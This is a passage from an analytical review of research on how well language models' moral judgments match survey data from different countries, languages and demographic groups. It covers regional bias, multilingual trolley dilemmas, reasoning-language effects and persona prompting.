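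Part of the difference may come from the method. The earlier study measured most models by the probabilities they assigned to sentences, but OpenAI's chat models by the numbers they gave when asked. *EvalMORAAL* tested every model both ways, and asking for a number raised the correlation by about .10 on the World Values Survey and .17 on the Pew questions. The gap between BLOOM and GPT-4o in the earlier study was .55 on the World Values Survey, so most of it probably reflects a real difference between the models.

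Three OpenAI models appear in both studies, which makes it possible to compare the correlations they got.

| Model | World Values Survey, earlier study | World Values Survey, *EvalMORAAL* | Pew, earlier study | Pew, *EvalMORAAL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .54 | .70 | .57 | .67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .47 | .84 | .68 | .83 |
| GPT-4o | .50 | .89 | .62 | .88 |

GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on the World Values Survey in one study and much better in a later one, although what the models had learned had not changed. The later prompt told the models to recall a country's norms before scoring anything, which probably explains much of the change, though the studies also differed in other ways. Someone who asks a judge "Is this act wrong?" doesn't give it that instruction or even name a country. The .89 therefore measures how well GPT-4o can describe moral norms when a researcher asks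 for them, and a judge may not use that knowledge.

Reasoning ability didn't help much either. OpenAI's o1-mini, which is built to reason at length before answering, had the lowest World Values Survey correlation of the 20 models (.67), although it did well on the Pew questions (.84).

### What the regional gap means

The correlation, averaged over the 20 models, was .82 for Western regions and .61 for the rest of the world. When Mohammadi and colleagues grouped the models by performance, they also found that the models matched Western Europe and North America best, and sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East less well. The earlier Utrecht study also found that models match WEIRD countries best.

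A high overall correlation is compatible with knowing almost nothing about individual countries. People nearly everywhere think that stealing is harder to justify than divorce. Imagine a model that has learned the worldwide average for each topic and gives that same number for every country. Its correlation with the real country figures would be

r = √(variance between topics / total variance)

If differences between topics make up 64% of the variation in the survey, a model that predicts each topic's average rating for every country has a correlation of .80 with the survey, even though it doesn't distinguish Sweden from Pakistan. If they make up 81%, the correlation is .90. A correlation over all 1,045 combinations of country and topic therefore can't separate how well a model predicts differences between topics from how well it predicts differences between countries. A researcher who wants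 *h_g(x)* for a particular country needs a model that predicts both.

The regional gap could be partly an artefact. In a country where most people call nearly everything on the list unjustifiable, the topic averages lie close together, so there is less variation for a model to match. Suppose that a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 everywhere and are unrelated to the true averages. The correlation will be about .89 where the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, and about .71 where their standard deviation is 0.2. This difference is nearly as wide as the gap in *EvalMORAAL*, even though the model is equally accurate in both places.

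The Euclidean distances are a useful second measure because they record the size of the errors directly, so a narrow spread of opinion doesn't inflate them. Zewail and colleagues still found the largest distances outside the West. The two research groups used different surveys and measures, and mostly different models, so it's hard to see how an artefact in one study would also produce the result in the other.

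In the earlier Utrecht study, the models made their largest errors on acts that most people condemn and some of their smallest on highly disputed ones. Averaged over all the models, the error was 0.95 for political violence, 0.92 for suicide, 0.84 for stealing property and 0.80 for taking a bribe, compared with 0.36 for the death penalty and 0.38 for euthanasia. A model that gives a lukewarm answer to everything would produce the same result. Its answer would be close to the national average where opinion is divided, because that average lies near the middle of the scale, but far from it where nearly everyone condemns the act and the average is at the end of the scale. A small error on euthanasia is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the dispute about it.

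The way the researchers coded the Pew answers adds to this problem. They scored "morally acceptable" as +1, "morally unacceptable" as −1, and "not a moral issue" as 0. If everyone in one country thinks contraception isn't a moral issue, and another country is evenly split between acceptable and unacceptable, both countries score 0. A judge that rates contraception as wrong contradicts everyone in the first country but only half the people in the second.

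*EvalMORAAL* tests whether other models could check a judge in place of a survey. Each model's written reasoning, with the country and topic removed, was marked valid or invalid by the other 19. Models whose reasoning was approved more often also tended to match the World Values Survey better (a correlation of .74 across the 20 models). On the Pew questions the correlation was only .39, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Models that share a Western lean could also approve of each other's reasoning because of it, so their approval is a weak substitute for asking people.

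### Why the models lean towards the West

The usual explanation is the training text. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) cites the concern that too much emphasis on English-language data can hide real linguistic and cultural variety. Zewail and colleagues suspect that when the training text contains little about a society, the model fills the gap with patterns from the societies the text covers most. They compare this to how people stereotype groups they have seldom met.

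This predicts larger errors about societies that publish less, or less freely. Atari told Dolan that models may be more accurate about countries with greater press freedom, and gave the Netherlands and Sweden as examples. But those countries are also rich, almost everyone there is online, and many people write in English. With only 48 countries, it would be difficult to separate the effect of press freedom from the effects of other factors that accompany it. Press freedom might also affect the survey answers, because people used to being careful about what they say in public may give more conventional answers.

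*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found no consistent relationship between how good a model is at a language and how well its answers match the values of that language's speakers. The study compared models' answers with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched the speakers better as their command of the language improved, but the results for OpenAI's models and the research institute AI2's OLMo models were inconsistent. This suggests that scarce text in the local language isn't the main reason models represent some societies poorly. However, all four languages are European, so the study can't rule out that more text would help with Hausa or Urdu.

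Atari also points to the stage of training in which human raters steer a model towards safe and polite answers, since many of the raters are Western. The best test would be to ask a base model and its instruction-tuned version about the same countries. If both leaned Western, the cause would be the training text, and if only the tuned version did, it would be the raters. The Utrecht correlations don't settle the question, because many of the older untuned models had correlations near zero and so can't be said to lean towards any country. Tuning may have created the Western lean, or it may have made the models good enough at the task for the lean to show.

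A simpler possibility is that models give too similar an answer for every country. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) applied a moral questionnaire across 19 cultural contexts and found that models homogenize moral diversity. If Nigerians rate a set of values at 4.2 on average, Americans rate them at 3.5, and a model gives 3.7 for both, it overestimates the Americans by 0.2 and underestimates the Nigerians by 0.5. This invented model reproduces the main result of Zewail and colleagues, in both the direction and relative size of the errors, even though it gives the same answer for both countries, because that answer is closer to the American average.

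How a researcher can correct the estimates depends on whether a model homogenizes societies or stereotypes them. If it ranks countries in the right order but understates the differences between them, spreading its estimates out would fix much of the error, and a modest amount of survey data would be enough to work out how far. If it has the wrong picture of each society, every country needs its own data. The errors about particular values suggest that understated differences aren't the only problem. The models underestimated Purity in most countries and overestimated Care and Authority in Western ones. A model that gave every country the same answer could produce this pattern only if that answer sat at a different level for each value.

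Who builds the model might also matter. In the earlier Utrecht study, a version of Falcon, developed by a research institute in Abu Dhabi, matched the Pew answers well in parts of the Middle East. This is suggestive, but a correlation over eight topics in one country is very imprecise, and with many models and 39 countries, some good matches will occur by chance.

### Whether a judge should match every society

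Most of this research treats the Western lean as a fault. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) examined the possible effects of removing it. They put World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and the Chinese model Qwen, and measured how close each model's answers were to those of WEIRD countries. Then they checked whether the answers conflicted with human rights principles. Because a critic could object that such principles are themselves Western, they used three regional charters, from Asia, the Middle East and Africa, as well as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

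BLOOM and Qwen gave less WEIRD and more culturally varied answers, but their answers were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, especially on gender and equality. Some models' answers endorsed, for example, the claim that a husband should always know where his wife is. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the risk of reproducing discriminatory beliefs rises as models represent more cultures. They doubt that building human rights principles into a model's training would fully resolve the conflict between cultural representation and human rights.

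Five models are few for such a conclusion, and they differ in size, age and quality as well as in culture. BLOOM is especially hard to interpret because its correlation with the World Values Survey in the Utrecht study was about zero. Its answers may differ from WEIRD ones without matching any other society's. A model that answered at random would also look less WEIRD and agree with some sexist statements. To show a real trade-off, a study would need a model that matches, say, Egyptian opinion accurately and endorses discriminatory statements because many Egyptians do.

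The conflict would still arise for an accurate judge. Take the principle that *a husband has no more right to keep track of his wife than she has to keep track of him*, and a case in which a man insists on knowing where his wife is but won't tell her where he goes. In a society where most people side with the man, a judge that represents them faithfully will report a counterexample to the principle. A philosopher could reasonably call the majority's view one of the shared prejudices that led Rawls to amend his method. A judge trained to respect human rights would side with the wife, and the philosopher would not learn that people disagree about the case.

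She could avoid choosing by asking the model separately for its own verdict and for its estimate of what people in that society would say. But the estimate is only as good as the model's knowledge of the society, and Zewail and colleagues found that this knowledge was worst for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Western philosophers are also least likely to notice mistakes about those regions.

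## How the verdict changes with the language of the question

There is plenty of evidence that a model's verdicts change with the language of the question, but very little that they move towards what speakers of that language think. Translating a case would show how different populations judge it only if both were true. For example, a philosopher who wants to know how Egyptians would judge the husband who insists on knowing where his wife is could ask the model in Arabic. Its answer might reflect Arabic speakers' morality, because they wrote much of the Arabic text it learned from, and the same could be done in dozens of languages at almost no cost. One reason for doubt is that Zewail and colleagues' models still underestimated non-Western moral values when prompted in local languages.

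### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The widest test uses the self-driving-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 short versions of these dilemmas and used Google Translate to produce them in 107 languages. They listed the two groups of possible victims in both orders, which made 98,440 prompts. They gave these to 19 models, the newest from 2024, and compared the answers with those of Moral Machine players in 130 countries.

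Six numbers describe a model's preferences: how often it spares humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high social status over people of low status. The misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between these shares and the human ones, and ranges from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. The average scores across languages, weighted by number of speakers, ran from 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.45 for GPT-4o-mini. A score of 0.6 means a typical preference is about 25 percentage points from the human figure, and only three models did better. Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's poor score mainly to its all-or-nothing answers. For example, it always saved humans over pets, while some players saved the pets.

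The score has a serious weakness. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each prompt got a single answer. A human share of 75% means that people disagree, whereas a model's share of 75% means that it answered some prompts one way and some the other. Suppose that 75% of people favour the same side on all six dimensions. A model that always sides with the majority is off by 0.25 each time and scores 0.61. A model that tosses a coin is also off by 0.25 each time and also scores 0.61. (GPT-4o-mini's 1.45 is too large for this to be the whole explanation, because always siding with the majority can't cost more than 1.22.)

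The answers clearly depended on the language. The standard deviation of a model's preferences across languages was between 14.7 and 24.7 points. But the pattern makes little cultural sense. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by the preferences of Llama 3.1 70B, Dutch fell into a group with Hausa, Tamil and Yoruba, German with Persian and Swahili, and English with Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. The model was more likely to spare animals in the Dutch group than in any other. The human players fall into quite different clusters.

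Some of this variation is probably ordinary sensitivity to wording. For two Llama models and 14 languages, the researchers also reworded the opening sentence in five ways without changing the language. At least four of the five versions got the same answer in 76% of cases. In the other 24%, rewording alone split the answers more evenly.

Jin and colleagues found no sign that models do worse in languages with fewer speakers. The correlation between a language's misalignment score and its number of speakers was between −.07 and .09 for every model. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, was less misaligned in Luxembourgish (0.37) than in English (0.58). This is encouraging, but the number of speakers is a crude measure of how much text a model has seen. Hindi has far more speakers than Swedish, but not correspondingly more text online. Similar scores also don't show that the models understood the languages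 equally well, because a model that barely understands a language may answer almost at random, and random answers can score about as well as the best model did.

The results also depend on the quality of the translations. Online workers rated them for only 44 of the languages, often with one rater per language. The only rater for Polish gave an average of 2.3 out of 5, and the only rater for Danish gave 5. Because newer models often refuse to choose who dies, the researchers ended each prompt with the start of an answer, "it should save". Moral Machine players also had to choose, so the comparison is fair, but forcing a choice hides how many models or people would have declined to make one.

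### Whether the answers move towards the speakers

Comparing languages with countries is awkward, because English has to stand for Nigeria and Jamaica as well as the United States. A better approach is to have people judge cases in their own language and check whether a model agrees with them in that language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Model, Many Morals* for Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, with 194 cases per language. They tested 13 models with downloadable weights, all much smaller than the leading ones.

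The models matched Hindi speakers' verdicts in Hindi much less well than they matched English speakers' verdicts in English, so asking in Hindi did not give access to Hindi speakers' intuitions. Their F1 scores, which measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If the correct answers are evenly split between two options, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 0.33, so the Hindi score looks more like a failure to do the task than a different morality. On another set of cases, which Chinese annotators had judged in Chinese, the models did best in Russian.

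Farid and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed the moral values that the human judges reported in a questionnaire. Concern for care did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no value predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With fewer than 200 cases per language, the study could easily have missed weak links. But the few links it found were inconsistent, with concern for fairness associated with the models' choices in opposite directions in English and Spanish.

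One of their examples shows how a verdict can change for reasons unrelated to culture. Somebody says they have stopped exercising with their trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself. In English, Chinese and Spanish, a model accepted this as reasonable. In Arabic, it called the decision unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train people effectively. In Russian, it accepted the explanation but took the break as a sign that the trainer was inefficient. The model seems to have misread the story in both Arabic and Russian, but this changed the verdict only in Arabic.

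Vicario and colleagues tested whether a model's answers preserve the differences between countries. They asked GPT-4o-mini 13 survey questions about whether acts are justifiable, ten times each, in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. Then they calculated how far apart each pair of countries was in the survey and in the model's answers. The model's answers varied by language, but WEIRD countries tended to be closer to the rest of the world in those answers than in the survey. Countries that share a single survey language, such as Mexico and Argentina, necessarily got identical answers, even if their people's views differ.

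The model's answers often varied between languages on different topics from those that divide people between countries. In the surveys, people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex than people elsewhere, but the model's answers on these topics stayed close to the WEIRD range in every language. People in nearly every country agree that political violence is hard to justify, yet the model's answers about it differed more between languages than the survey answers do between countries. A philosopher who treated each language as a society would wrongly conclude that the world is divided over political violence and largely agrees about abortion.

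GPT-4o-mini is old and small, but *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. The choice of model affected the verdicts more than the choice of language. The average correlation was .88 between one model's verdicts in two languages and .81 between two models' verdicts in the same language. On contested stories, the figures were .70 and .62. This is evidence against the idea that a language carries its speakers' morality, which should make different models more alike when asked in the same language. The study had no human verdicts from speakers of five of the six languages, so it couldn't test whether the remaining differences between languages match differences between their speakers.

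### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

Translating a case changes the language the model reads and usually the language it reasons in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) first showed the combined effect in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, where they gave five models 847 posts from the Reddit forum about everyday quarrels. The models were more lenient than the forum's users, and translating the posts changed the models' verdicts.

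In January 2026 the same researchers published a design that separates the two changes, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. It works as follows:

1. Each story exists in English and in Chinese.
2. The researchers tell the model to write out its reasoning in English or in Chinese, regardless of the language of the story. This gives four combinations.
3. For each combination, they record the share of stories in which the model says that the narrator was at fault.
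4. They compare combinations that differ in only one respect.

The following invented figures, in percent, show the calculation.

| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 45 | 38 |
| Story in Chinese | 42 | 35 |

Moving across either row changes only the reasoning language and lowers the share by 7 points, while moving down either column changes only the story's language and lowers it by 3. Li and colleagues average the absolute differences, so the reasoning effect here is 7 points and the input effect is 3.

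The real results were close to this. Across nine models, changing the reasoning language moved the share by 7.16 points on average for the Reddit posts, and changing the language of the story moved it by 3.46. For 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34. The ratio, roughly two to one, was about the same when the translations came from Google Translate instead of a language model.

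The language of the story can change many individual verdicts without changing the overall share of "at fault" verdicts. Suppose that translating 100 stories turns eight verdicts from "at fault" to "not at fault" and another eight the other way. Sixteen verdicts have changed, but the share is the same. If changing the reasoning language instead turns twelve verdicts to "not at fault" and four to "at fault", sixteen have again changed, but the share drops by 8 points. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the Reddit posts, changing the story's language and changing the reasoning language flipped similar numbers of verdicts in all nine models. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped more verdicts in four of the models. Both languages matter to someone looking for counterexamples, because they care about particular cases.

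Models were generally more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese, but they mostly kept the same moral priorities rather than adopting a Chinese moral outlook. The researchers scored each story for how strongly it involved values such as care, loyalty and authority, and measured how much each value affected a model's verdicts. The ranking of the values stayed nearly the same across the four combinations (an average rank correlation of .88). The paper also describes individual exceptions, in which a model's reasoning in Chinese appealed to different values.

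The cause of the leniency is uncertain. The instruction described the model as "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", so it assigned an identity as well as a language. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. Some models did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story, although the reasoning effect remained larger among those that did. With only one pair of languages, it is unclear whether Chinese in particular makes models lenient or whether any language other than English would.

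### Habits of saying yes and no

A verdict can also appear to change when only the way of answering has changed. Huang and colleagues asked about each story in opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" When the models had to begin with yes or no, every model leaned towards "no" in every language, by 11 points on average. If a model's share of "wrong" verdicts averages 0.60 across the two wordings, an 11-point lean makes it 0.49 when the question is whether the act was wrong and 0.71 when the question is whether it was right. The lean also varies by model and language, so a model can seem more permissive in one language only because its lean towards "no" is stronger there.

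"Yes" and "no" are harder to interpret after a negative question. If someone asks "Do you not agree with what he did?", a "yes" can mean "yes, I agree" or "yes, you're right, I don't". Languages have different conventions for this, and the models followed no single rule even within one language. When the opening word was read by a fixed rule, it contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 31% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3% of replies to plain ones. The full sentences gave nearly the same verdicts for both kinds of question. This is a problem for measuring *m(x)* from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", because that method ignores the rest of the sentence. Huang and colleagues recommend reading the whole sentence, or having the model choose between complete statements while balancing both the order of the statements and the wording of the question.

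### People who answer in a foreign language

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, reported that people, too, judge moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language than in their native one. Later studies mostly found people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when using a foreign language. An early explanation was that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to killing, so people give more weight to the number of lives saved.

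In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found that using a foreign language made people more willing to push the man off the footbridge, but not more willing to divert the trolley. It weakened their emotions in both cases, so weaker emotions can't explain why only one verdict changed. Geipel and colleagues propose that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to call to mind, which matters when an act clearly breaks one.

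The effect is small. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a meta-analysis that found it only for dilemmas with direct contact, such as Footbridge, and even there it fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. It may also depend on the language being foreign to the speaker. In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023) gave 16 dilemmas to 52 students who had spoken Catalan and Spanish from an early age, half in each language, and the language made no difference.

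Li and colleagues suggest that their models resemble bilingual people, and in some ways they do. In both, a change of language tends to make judgments more lenient. The shifts may also be similar in size. The models' average shift was about 7 percentage points, and near an even split, the threshold for a small effect is about 10. A model might also recall norms less well in a language where it has read less about them, as Geipel and colleagues propose for people.

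However, a person has a native language, and the human effect depends on how foreign the second language is. A model learns all its languages from text, usually with far more English than anything else, and it is unclear which should count as foreign to a model built in China. The human studies also concern life-and-death dilemmas, while Li and colleagues tested everyday quarrels. Even if the parallel held, it wouldn't help the philosopher with the Egyptian case, because an Italian who becomes readier to push the man when reading in English hasn't acquired the moral views of the English. If models do behave like bilingual people, that is a reason to expect their verdicts to shift without moving towards the views of the new language's speakers.

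### What a search gains from translating its cases

Translation can still test whether a verdict is stable. Suppose a search has found the man who uses his father's ashes as a doorstop, and 95% of the model's English answers condemn him. The researcher can translate the case into five languages, ask in each whether the act was wrong and whether it was right, and repeat each question ten times. At a cent per verdict, this costs about a dollar. If the answers condemn him in all five languages, the verdict probably doesn't depend on an accident of English phrasing. If the Hindi answers excuse him, she should check the translation and the model's reasoning before drawing any conclusion, because the model may have misread the jar as an ornament.

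She also needs a comparison within English. Jin and colleagues' rewordings split the answers in about a quarter of cases without any change of language, so a verdict that flips in one language out of five may be at least as stable as one that flips in one English rewording out of five. The effect of language needs explaining only if translation flips the verdict clearly more often than rewording does, and even then the explanation could be poor comprehension.

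A model can give the same verdict in every language even when the speakers of those languages disagree. GPT-4o-mini gave similar answers about abortion in dozens of languages, although views on abortion differ widely among the countries where they are spoken. A search that discards every case whose verdict changes in translation can therefore still keep cases on which whole societies disagree with the model. The case of the man with the doorstop could pass this test in all five languages even if most people in a country where one of them is spoken saw nothing wrong with what he did.

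## Whether a model told to answer as a member of a group does so

If translating a case doesn't bring a model's verdict closer to those of the people who speak the language, a researcher can try persona prompting, which means telling the model whom to answer as. With enough personas like the Catholic woman from Gdańsk, mixed in the proportions of a real population, the researcher could simulate a whole survey. This assumes that a short description is enough to make a model answer as real people of that description would. The evidence is mostly discouraging. For some groups, a model's answers are closer to the group's real answers when the prompt doesn't mention the group.

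### Simulated voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, called the method silicon sampling and reported an early success with GPT-3. They reasoned that internet text contains the views of many kinds of people, though it overrepresents some, and that a suitable description might steer a model towards any of them. They took real participants in a large US election survey and wrote a first-person backstory for each, with details such as race, gender, age, party and churchgoing. GPT-3 then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". Because the backstories came from a representative survey, the simulated voters had the right mix of people despite the skew in the training text. In the notation used earlier, the survey supplies the weights *w_g* and the model has to supply only the group shares *h_g*.

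When GPT-3 simulated the votes of survey participants, the Republican share was 39.1% in 2012 (compared with 40.4% among the participants themselves), 43.2% in 2016 (compared with 47.7%) and 47.2% in 2020 (compared with 41.2%). The simulated vote matched the individual participant's actual vote 85% to 89% of the time. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included anyone's 2020 vote.

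However, the backstories included the person's party and their position from liberal to conservative, which nearly reveal the vote. GPT-3 predicted strong partisans' votes correctly 97% of the time. For independents, it was right 59%, 62% and 53% of the time in the three elections, where guessing would get 50%. Argyle and colleagues fairly point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. But few traits predict what someone thinks of the man with the doorstop as well as party predicts a vote, so simulating people's answers to a moral case is mostly like simulating independents' votes.

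### Measuring how far a model is from a group

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether giving a judge a demographic profile brings its ratings closer to those of the group the profile names. They used 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were instruction-tuned, and the other eleven were base versions of the same models. The models rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness, all on a five-point scale. None of these ratings is a moral verdict. The 43,402 human ratings came from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were recorded.

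The researchers read off the probability a model gave to each of the five answers, once with a profile ("you are White", say) and once without. They then compared both sets of probabilities with the ratings of people in that group. The comparison uses the earth mover's distance. If the probability on each point of the scale is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work that turns the model's piles into the group's, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. On a five-point scale,

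EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

where *P_k* is the model's total share on the first *k* points and *Q_k* is the group's. The formula works because any surplus on the first *k* points has to cross to point *k* + 1. The distance can't exceed 4, so the similarity score s = 1 − EMD/4 runs from 0 (opposite ends of the scale) to 1 (a perfect match).

One of the Reddit comments complains about politicians telling women what they can do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". The table compares their ratings with the output of Llama 70B, which was told in its prompt that it was a woman.

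| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | .50 | 0 | .25 | 0 | .25 |
| Model with the woman profile | .84 | .13 | .02 | .01 | 0 |
| Women, running total | .50 | .50 | .75 | .75 | 1 |
| Model, running total | .84 | .97 | .99 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | .34 | .47 | .24 | .25 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.30, so the similarity is 1 − 1.30/4, or about 0.67. Without the profile, the model put most of its probability on points 3 and 4. Its distance from the women's answers was then 1.45 and its similarity was 0.64, so the profile brought the model slightly closer to them.

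The averages look much worse. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the women's average was 0.375, while the model's was 0.62 without the profile and 0.05 with it. The model went from rating the comment too offensive to rating it hardly offensive, but its score still rose a little because half of the women had chosen the lowest point. Four men also rated the comment, two at point 2 and two at point 3, and their average was also 0.375, which is why Occhipinti and colleagues compare whole distributions. Four raters can't tell us what women in general think of one comment, so the results that matter are averages over thousands of texts.

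### Whom the profiles helped

When given no profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Average similarity was 0.089 higher for White raters than for Black raters in the base models and 0.047 higher in the instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving about 36% of the ratings by one point on the scale. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

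Part of the racial gap arises because fewer Black people had rated each text, and a group's distribution is harder to match when it has only one or two ratings. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps in the base models shrank a lot, and a few reversed. The gaps also shrank in the instruction-tuned models, but all twelve still matched White raters better than Black raters. Which group a model matches by default also depends on the task. For offensiveness, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high-school education or less.

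Adding a profile improved ten of the eleven base models and on average brought them closer to every group. The gain was small, about 0.014. Among the instruction-tuned models, profiles helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

That average of roughly zero combines opposite effects. Profiles moved the instruction-tuned models slightly closer to White people and men, and further from Asian people, women and Black people. The loss was largest for Black raters, at −0.033 over the three tasks (95% interval −0.048 to −0.020). On offensiveness alone, the loss for Black raters was −0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the ratings one point in the wrong direction. On the same task, the loss was −0.035 for both Asian people and women, and −0.087 for Black women. No minority group had a loss on politeness.

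Larger models agreed more closely with people in general than small ones did, but they gained no more from the profiles. A larger model may therefore rate a text more sensibly without being better at predicting how one group's ratings differ from another's.

### Real differences and imagined ones

A faithful profile should move a model's ratings by as much as the group's own ratings differ from the average. Black raters scored the comments 0.052 above the overall average for offensiveness, and the Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080, about one and a half times the human difference. Women hardly differed from the average (0.003), yet their profile raised the ratings by 0.039. Asian raters scored the emails 0.027 below average for politeness, but their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.029. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile activates a stereotype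 of the group, in this case an expectation that its members take offence more easily.

The exaggeration can't be the whole reason the models lost accuracy, though. If a model's ratings without a profile match the average of all raters, they are 0.052 too low for Black raters, and raising them by 0.080 makes them 0.028 too high, which is an improvement. But if the ratings start 0.10 above the average, they are already 0.048 too high for Black raters, and the profile makes them 0.128 too high. The results fit the second case. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more agreement the model lost (a correlation of −.93). On politeness, where the models had been rating the emails much too low, raising the ratings mostly helped, even though only five of eleven profiles moved them in the direction the group really differed.

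So a change in agreement reflects both the correction of a general error and the representation of a group. Subtracting one profile's effect from another's removes the effect of the general correction. The table below shows these differences, calculated from the published averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Difference in ratings | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
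| Offensiveness, Black minus White | .070 | .075 | .106 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | .043 | .019 | .047 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | .029 | −.032 | −.048 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −.003 | .018 | .043 |

The results are too mixed to conclude simply that base models represent groups and tuned models stereotype them. Base models reproduced the racial difference in judgments of offensiveness almost exactly, and tuned models did the same for intimacy. Both reversed the racial difference for politeness. Both also produced a difference between men's and women's judgments of offensiveness that people do not show, and it was larger in the tuned models.

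Of these tasks, rating offensiveness is the closest to judging the harmless but offensive acts that Haidt and colleagues asked about. But finding an act offensive is different from judging it wrong, as the Philadelphia students' answers showed. A profile that leads a model to exaggerate how offended Black Americans are might have no effect on its moral verdicts, or might distort them even more.

### Text about a group and text by it

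One explanation for the stereotypes is that people seldom state their race or gender when they write. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, point out that a phrase like "a blind person" is at least as likely to come from someone writing about blind people as from a blind writer. A model that has learned what usually follows the phrase may therefore answer the way an outsider imagines the group would.

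Researchers compared the answers of 3,200 people in the United States with those of four models from 2023, which were told to answer as people with one of 16 identities. Some of the people answered as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of a different group would. The researchers checked which set of human answers each model's persona resembled more. When asked what it is like to have their identity in America today, the models' White personas were closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, their personas with impaired vision in 18, and their non-binary personas in 16. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, because neither the people's answers nor the personas'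 differed much by group.

For nearly every identity and measure, a hundred answers from a model also varied less than a hundred from people. On five-point scales, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the points. Non-binary personas, for instance, repeatedly complained that others ignored their pronouns, while real non-binary people described a variety of pronouns and experiences. Raising the temperature to make GPT-4's answers more random didn't solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, the text turned to nonsense, and the answers still varied less in meaning than the human ones.

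Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training that rewards a model for predicting the likeliest text, and they expect newer models trained the same way to share the problem. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the standard training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers use each continuation. If 70% of writers continue a sentence one way and 30% another, the best probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. All four of their models had also been further trained to follow instructions, which is another possible cause of the flattening.

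### Whether a different prompt solves the problem

These personas may have failed because the researchers introduced them badly. Wang and colleagues found that a name such as Darnell Pierre usually produced answers closer to those of real Black men than the label "Black man" did. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine ways of introducing a persona across five models. The prompt could address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a person, or continue an interview in which the person has just stated her race and gender. It could identify the person by a name, an ordinary description, or a description with category labels.

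The prompt's wording strongly affected how personas described themselves. When the model OLMo-2-32B was told to think of a Hispanic person, 99% of its self-descriptions weren't in English, but in the interview format all of them were in English. Names and the interview format also reduced stock words such as "resilience" for Black personas.

The gain was smaller for survey opinions. With ordinary descriptions, the interview format reduced the best model's average distance from real Americans' answers from about 0.14 to 0.12 (random answers scored 0.25). The format helped for all eight groups tested. But two of the five models did worse than random answers. One of them, Llama 70B, was good at picking the majority's opinion but scored poorly because it put nearly all its probability on a single answer.

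Occhipinti and colleagues then tried an interview format on their own rating tasks, and the results got worse. Adding a profile now moved the instruction-tuned models away from all sixteen groups, and the loss for Black raters went from −0.027 to −0.035. This need not contradict the findings of Lutz and colleagues, who measured something different. They compared one persona prompt with another and never ran the questions without a persona. Perhaps the interview is a better way to ask about opinions, but the persona inside it still adds nothing.

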